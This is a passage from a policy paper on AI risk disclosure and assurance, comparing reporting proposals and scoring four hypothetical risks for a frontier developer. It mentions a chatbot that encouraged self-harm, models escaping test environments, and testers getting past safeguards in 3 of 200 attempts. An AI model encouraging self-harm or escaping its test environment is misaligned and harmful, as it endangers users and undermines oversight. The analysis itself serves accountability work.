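Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from demand for audits. They do take seriously the danger of auditors depending on their clients, and propose that auditors disclose financial ties, that people wait before moving between auditing and the industry, and that standard contracts stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the American accounting board that Lamoreaux studied.

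They are more tentative about payment, and urge that someone explore alternatives to having the developer pay. The Gujarat trial supports going further. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, and a regulator could assign the auditors. With so few developers and qualified auditors, the assignment could hardly be random. Auditors also need time to learn how a complex company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for more than a year in such cases.

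Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. If an auditor copies model weights or a test for biological weapons, that copy could also be stolen. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or using AI to summarise material that nobody outside may see. The summaries would be a problem if the auditor had to trust the developer's AI to write them.

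The shortage of skilled auditors may be harder to solve. An accounting firm knows how to trace a figure to its source but probably can't judge whether a test for biological risk makes sense. A small evaluation group has the opposite strengths, but the developers it audits can offer its staff much higher pay. The two could work together, as the proposal suggests. If governments demanded audits before enough qualified people existed, developers would buy cheap audits, much as Gujarat's factories did.

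Finally, an assurer needs agreed criteria. According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ Relevant to European Union* (2025), the ESRS are suitable criteria because a recognised organisation developed them through a transparent process. No recognised organisation has developed such criteria for loss of control, and developers still lack common metrics for it. An assurer could use the developer's own safety framework instead, but then a developer with a lax framework could receive the same clean conclusion as one with a strict framework.

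Lawmakers can require assurance on some disclosures before criteria exist for all of them. One of the IAASB's model reports combines reasonable assurance on some disclosures with limited assurance on others. California could define a reportable escape from a test environment and require reasonable assurance on the number of escapes, but only limited assurance on the developer's account of its safety process. An outside reviewer could publish a critique of the developer's overall estimate of catastrophic risk instead of an assurance conclusion.

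## Applying the two tests to a frontier developer

An assurer can check a report only after somebody has decided what belongs in it. Researchers, a nonprofit and a committee that advises the SEC have proposed what companies should report about AI, but most of the proposals would let a developer leave out harm that costs it nothing. Applying both tests to a hypothetical developer shows how much the choice of rule matters and how often the result depends on a number nobody knows.

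### Proposals for reporting on AI

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups, would leave the law as it is. Its *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) is a draft guide to covering AI in reports that companies already write under the ESRS, ISSB or GRI standards, none of which has an AI topic. The guide's four parts cover governance, strategy, the management of impacts and risks, and metrics and targets. Under strategy, it suggests disclosing the percentage of revenue from high-risk uses such as law enforcement and mental health advice.

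The draft keeps each standard's own definition of materiality, so a company that reports under ISSB standards could follow the whole draft and still omit a harm that only outsiders bear. The draft also acknowledges that many of AI's effects are hard to measure numerically, and it lets companies choose their own metrics. This approach is realistic, but it won't make different developers' reports comparable.

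Saeri and colleagues would give companies less choice. All large companies would report on a short core list of risks, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, and each would add any others that its sector is vulnerable to or that its role in AI makes it responsible for. Companies would also have to link each safeguard to the risk it addresses. The OECD's revised questionnaire doesn't ask for this, so a developer can describe its risk management at length without naming any risks. One precedent is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, under which a company lists every control and justifies including or excluding it.

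Saeri and colleagues do not settle who would write the list. If the list included cyberattacks but omitted the concentration of power, companies would have an official excuse to omit it too.

In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose relying on investor law. They want a permanent AI section in annual reports and a new item on Form 8-K, the notice for important events, so that companies report material AI incidents within four business days. They model this on a 2023 SEC rule on cybersecurity incidents, which they believe has worked, though they give no before-and-after figures. They examined 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025. About two-thirds of those they could classify were positive, and safety rarely came up.

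Under the proposal, a company would report an incident because of its effect on the company's operations, customers, compliance or finances, and a dangerous new capability alone would not be enough to require a report. The proposal would also make it harder for large companies to avoid public reporting by staying private. For instance, it would count everyone who invests through a shared fund as a separate shareholder. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public, but such a rule could still matter for OpenAI.

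The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee made a more modest request on 4 December 2025, recommending that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, and report how they use it and any material effects on their operations and consumers. The committee adopted the recommendation by 14 votes to 2, with two abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw called the recommendation very helpful. But SEC chair Paul Atkins rejected the idea the same day, saying that existing rules already require such information if it is material (Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025)).

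The SEC has not adopted AI-specific disclosure rules. In March 2026, Atkins said that "disclosure checklists" were no substitute for materiality, according to Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026). He has also spoken favourably of a "materiality overlay", which would let companies omit immaterial information even where a rule specifically requires it (Thomson Reuters' *SEC’s Atkins Says No-Action Policy Shift Yields Few Proxy Season Disruptions*). A company could then leave out much of the AI section that Strauss and colleagues want.

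Atkins and a senior colleague have suggested standardising some baseline risks to shorten filings, according to Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026). This could remove generic AI warnings and make the specific ones easier to find, but it could also reduce the most serious risks to a standard paragraph that companies can include without thinking about them.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) covers information too sensitive to publish. It proposes that developers tell governments how they train their models and what they plan to train next. Other developers and selected independent experts would receive only information about risks, incidents, near misses and safeguards, and developers would have to share their own information to receive anyone else's. The general public would receive nothing directly.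 Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, and developers have obvious reasons to prefer confidential reporting, but the case for secrecy is strong for some biological and cyber risks.

| Proposal | Who decides what matters | Main readers | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | The company, using existing tests | Depends on the type of report | No |
| Strauss and colleagues | The company, using the investor test | Investors | Yes |
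| SEC advisory committee | Fixed questions, with the company judging material effects | Investors | Yes |
| Saeri and colleagues | A standard list, with additions by sector and role | Public, investors and regulators | Not specified |
| Kolt and colleagues | Fixed categories of information | Governments, developers and selected experts | Either |

### Scoring four risks

Suppose a developer has revenue of $10 billion a year and a chatbot that handles a billion conversations a week. The developer scores severity on three scales and uses the highest score.

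| Score | How grave | People affected | Time to put right | Likelihood within five years | Financial effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inconvenience | Under 100 | Days | Under 1% | Under $10 million |
| 2 | Minor loss | 100–10,000 | Months | 1–10% | $10–100 million |
| 3 | Serious loss or distress | 10,000–1 million | Years | 10–50% | $100 million–$1 billion |
| 4 | Serious injury | 1–100 million | Decades | 50–90% | $1–10 billion |
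| 5 | Death | Over 100 million | Never | Over 90% | Over $10 billion |

The developer multiplies severity or financial effect by likelihood and reports anything that scores at least 10. For harm that has already happened, it ignores likelihood and reports anything with a severity of at least 4. It also reports any potential human-rights impact with a severity of 5, however unlikely, because the European standards give severity precedence over likelihood for these impacts. The developer chose these cut-offs itself, and another company could defend different ones.

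| Matter | Impact test | Financial test |
|---|---|---|
| Default on a computing contract | 3 × 3 = 9, fails | 5 × 3 = 15, passes |
| Chatbot that harms users | Severity 5, passes | 3 × 4 = 12, passes |
| Damage to the information ecosystem | 4 × 3 = 12, passes | 2 × 3 = 6, fails |
| Help with a biological attack | Severity 5, passes at any likelihood | 5 × 1 = 5 or 5 × 3 = 15, unclear |

### Default on a computing contract

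The developer has agreed to pay $30 billion for computing over five years. If its revenue stops growing, it will miss the payments due in the third year and could go bankrupt. Its finance staff put the chance at 15%. This is a guess about future sales, but the result doesn't depend much on it, because the score would still be 10 at 5%.

If the developer closed, 4,000 employees would lose their jobs. That is a serious loss, but most could find other work within months, so the impact score is 9. This assumes that no customer needs the model for anything urgent, which the developer can check by asking them. If hospitals relied on it and a sudden shutdown could injure patients, severity would rise to 4 and the score to 12.

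The supplier may want its prices kept secret, and the developer may not want rivals to know which chips it is buying. Investors need neither fact to understand the danger. Kolt and colleagues draw a similar line for incidents: a report would describe the hazardous use and leave out the model's architecture, training methods and data. A good report would give the total, the condition for default and the estimate:

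> The company has current revenue of $10 billion and must pay $6 billion a year for computing until 2031. If revenue stops growing, the company will be unable to make the payments due in 2029. Management puts the chance of this at about 15%, based on its sales forecasts.

### A chatbot that harms its users

Reviewers read 500,000 randomly chosen conversations from one week and find five in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm. That suggests about 10,000 such conversations a week. Because this estimate is based on only five cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 3,000 to 23,000.

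Nobody knows how many of these users later hurt themselves, or how many would have done so without the chatbot. The developer scores the severity at 5 because it has credible evidence that the chatbot contributed to at least one death. If the chatbot had contributed only to serious injuries that heal, the severity would be 4 and the matter would still pass.

The financial score could change more easily. Thirty families are suing, and the developer's lawyers think it will more likely than not have to pay a total of $100 million to $1 billion, but they have few precedents to go on. Strauss and colleagues cite *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court allowed a case over a teenager's suicide to proceed in May 2025, but the ruling did not decide who was responsible. If developers won a few early cases, the lawyers might lower the likelihood to 3 and the score to 9. The matter would then fail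 the financial test, even though just as many users were being harmed.

Under the European standards, the developer can report that its chatbot comforts people, but it can't subtract that benefit from the harm, even if the chatbot comforts far more people than it harms. The benefits and harms mostly fall on different people. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, Alphabet's AI principles committed it to proceed only where the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks. That is a reasonable way to decide whether to release a product, but outsiders can check the decision only if they see the benefits and harms separately.

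Cost is a weak objection here. At two minutes per conversation, the review takes about 16,700 hours. If reviewers cost $60 an hour, that comes to about $1 million, or 0.01% of the developer's revenue. A start-up would find this harder, but it could read a smaller sample and publish a wider range. Partnership on AI similarly recommends that disclosures reflect a company's size, complexity and exposure to AI.

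> The chatbot encouraged self-harm in five of 500,000 randomly sampled conversations, which suggests between 3,000 and 23,000 such conversations a week. The company does not know how many of the users in these conversations came to harm. Thirty families have sued the company, which expects to pay between $100 million and $1 billion.

### Damage to the information ecosystem

The developer's chatbot summarises the news, so fewer people visit the sites that reported it. Publishers have already lost income, and the developer scores this harm at 3, below its cut-off for actual harm. The larger danger is that local newspapers will close. The developer estimates that AI services together could close papers serving 4 million people, who would then have nobody reporting on their councils and courts. It scores the severity of this at 4, because of the number of people affected, and scores the likelihood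 at 3.

The likelihood score is little more than a guess, because newspapers were losing readers long before chatbots existed. If the developer lowered it to 2, the total score would be 8 and the matter would drop out of the report. The financial test gives only 6, since the developer expects at most a few claims for licence fees. An 8-K rule would not require disclosure either, because no single incident hurts the company.

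This harm can also go unreported because several developers cause it together. Suppose five developers have equal shares of the market and each counts only the 800,000 readers in its own share. Each scores severity at 3 and gets 3 × 3 = 9, so none of them reports the harm. A single company with the whole market would score 12 and have to report it.

Developers can avoid this by applying the threshold to the whole harm and then reporting their own contribution. The European standards support this method because they define severity by what happens to people, regardless of how many companies caused it. A small developer could fairly complain that it would have to report on every problem to which AI contributes. Regulators could exempt companies below a certain market share, such as 5%, as long as the larger ones reported the total harm.

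A developer might also argue that its own share makes no difference, because its users would switch to a rival if it stopped summarising the news. That may be true, and it is a good argument for an industry-wide rule. But legislators need to know the size of the combined harm to write such a rule. The standard list that Saeri and colleagues propose would help by making every developer answer the same question.

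The company's chatbot answers about a fifth of the news questions people ask AI services. It sends publishers 8 visits for every 1,000 answers, down from 30 two years ago. AI services together could contribute to the closure of newspapers serving 4 million people. The company estimates the chance of this at between 10% and 50%, but the estimate is a judgement, and the company has no reliable way to separate the effect of AI from older causes of newspaper closures.

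### Help with a biological attack

The last risk has no track record, because nobody has carried out a mass-casualty biological attack with a frontier model's help. The developer can still break the estimate into parts:

*extra attacks per year* = attempts per year × (chance of success with the model − chance without it)

Suppose the developer's most optimistic adviser expects one serious attempt at an attack every ten years and thinks the model, with its current safeguards, would raise the chance of success from 1% to 1.5%. That gives 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 extra successful attacks a year, or about a 0.25% chance of at least one over five years. The most pessimistic adviser expects one attempt a year and a rise from 2% to 7%, which gives 0.05 extra successful attacks a year and a 23% chance of at least one over five years. Neither adviser is being unreasonable, yet their annual estimates differ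 by a factor of 100.

Multiplying severity by likelihood gives a score of 5 with the first estimate and 15 with the second, so the developer could get either score by choosing its adviser. But under the rule on human rights, the developer must report the risk whichever adviser is right, because an attack could kill people. The financial test has no such rule, so its result still depends on the likelihood estimate. American courts weigh probability against magnitude without a fixed cut-off, so a cautious lawyer might include the risk anyway, as Anthropic's lawyers did.

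Critics can fairly say that without base rates the figures are invented. Saeri and colleagues suggest asking experts in a structured way. Their 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome (for example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) by 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual. These estimates are about AI in general and hardly help a company decide which of the 18 risks deserves the most attention. They would still be useful as a common starting point that no developer had chosen for itself.

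It might be better for governments, which have the intelligence, to estimate the number of attempted attacks, and for developers to estimate how much difference their models make, since they have access to them. Laboratory trials provide some evidence of that difference, although a successful attack requires much more than a good written plan.

Details about biological risk could also help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* that even raising awareness of how someone might misuse AI can increase the danger, and it proposes three tiers of reporting. Kolt and colleagues would give the list of biological training data only to governments, but would share test results and safeguards with governments and also with other developers and vetted experts. Each extra recipient could leak the information, as they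 acknowledge, so the most dangerous findings should probably go to fewer people than their general scheme allows.

Secrecy can also do harm if the people who could prevent an attack never hear of the danger. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes a clearinghouse that would collect reports of dangerous capabilities and pass the important ones to people who can respond.

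None of this justifies silence in the public report. As Saeri and colleagues point out, a company can acknowledge a weakness without describing its defences in detail. Listed American companies already describe how they manage cybersecurity risk in public, while operators of critical infrastructure give officials further details in confidence. The developer could publish the overall result of a trial without naming a pathogen or the step where the model helped most:

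In a controlled trial, people without training in biology scored 20% on a planning task using the internet and 35% when they also used the model with its safeguards switched off. The company cannot estimate the chance of an attack to within a factor of 100, but it reports the risk because an attack could kill many people. Outside testers got past the model's safeguards in 3 of 200 attempts, and the EU's AI Office has the full results.

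A reader who disagrees with the company could start from these sentences. "Our models could be misused" would give them nothing to dispute.

### Fines, liability and insurance

Alternatively, Allmendinger and colleagues suggest making the missing harms expensive enough to pass the investor test. Some authorities can already impose large fines. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine online services up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission can fine very large platforms up to 6% of worldwide revenue. For prohibited practices, the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

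Some evidence suggests that pressure from regulators, courts and the press changes how companies behave. Allmendinger and colleagues describe how the robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and how Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. They attribute such changes to this outside pressure rather than to disclosure. A few chosen examples don't show how often fines and lawsuits fail.

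Liability works best in the chatbot case, because the victims know who harmed them. It works less well for shared harm, though courts have found partial answers. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug during pregnancy to recover damages even though they could not identify which company had made the pills. Each manufacturer was liable in proportion to its market share. People in a town that has lost its newspaper have no comparable injury to sue over.

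Lawmakers could create a fine for damaging the news media, but they would first have to define the offence, and many people like getting their news from a chatbot. Even if lawmakers created the fine, the developer might leave the harm out of its filings. A fine of 7% of its revenue would be $700 million, which scores 3 for financial effect. The risk would reach the threshold of 10 only if the developer thought a fine more likely than not. An impact test would include the harm while lawmakers were still debating whether to forbid it.

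A penalty after a biological attack would be limited to what the company owns, but authorities can impose fines before anyone is hurt. The safeguard in the earlier example cost $200 million a year and saved shareholders only $25 million, so a guaranteed fine of more than $175 million a year for going without it would make it worth buying. Confidential reports like those Kolt and colleagues propose could help the regulator find out which safeguards work.

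A liability insurer pays when its client owes somebody money, so it has no reason to raise premiums for harm that creates no claim. Where claims are likely, it could charge careful developers less, and Partnership on AI lists insurers among the main users of system cards and incident reports. A law requiring developers to carry insurance would also guarantee victims compensation up to the policy's limit.

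Fines and liability can change a developer's conduct even if nobody reads its reports, whereas disclosure cannot. But they produce a poor public record. As Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge, filings would then record the financial risks that the authorities had created. Readers would learn that the developer might owe $700 million, but might not learn who had been hurt, how badly, or whether the harm was continuing. An impact report can include that information, even for harms that are legal or that no authority has yet considered.

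The two approaches can also interfere with each other, because a developer that faces heavy fines has a reason not to look for harm. Kolt and colleagues would protect companies from liability for taking part in the reporting scheme. If lawmakers made that protection too broad, a developer could escape responsibility for a harm by reporting it. Lawmakers could instead make the tests compulsory and bar claimants from using the report itself as evidence, while still letting them sue on the basis of other evidence.
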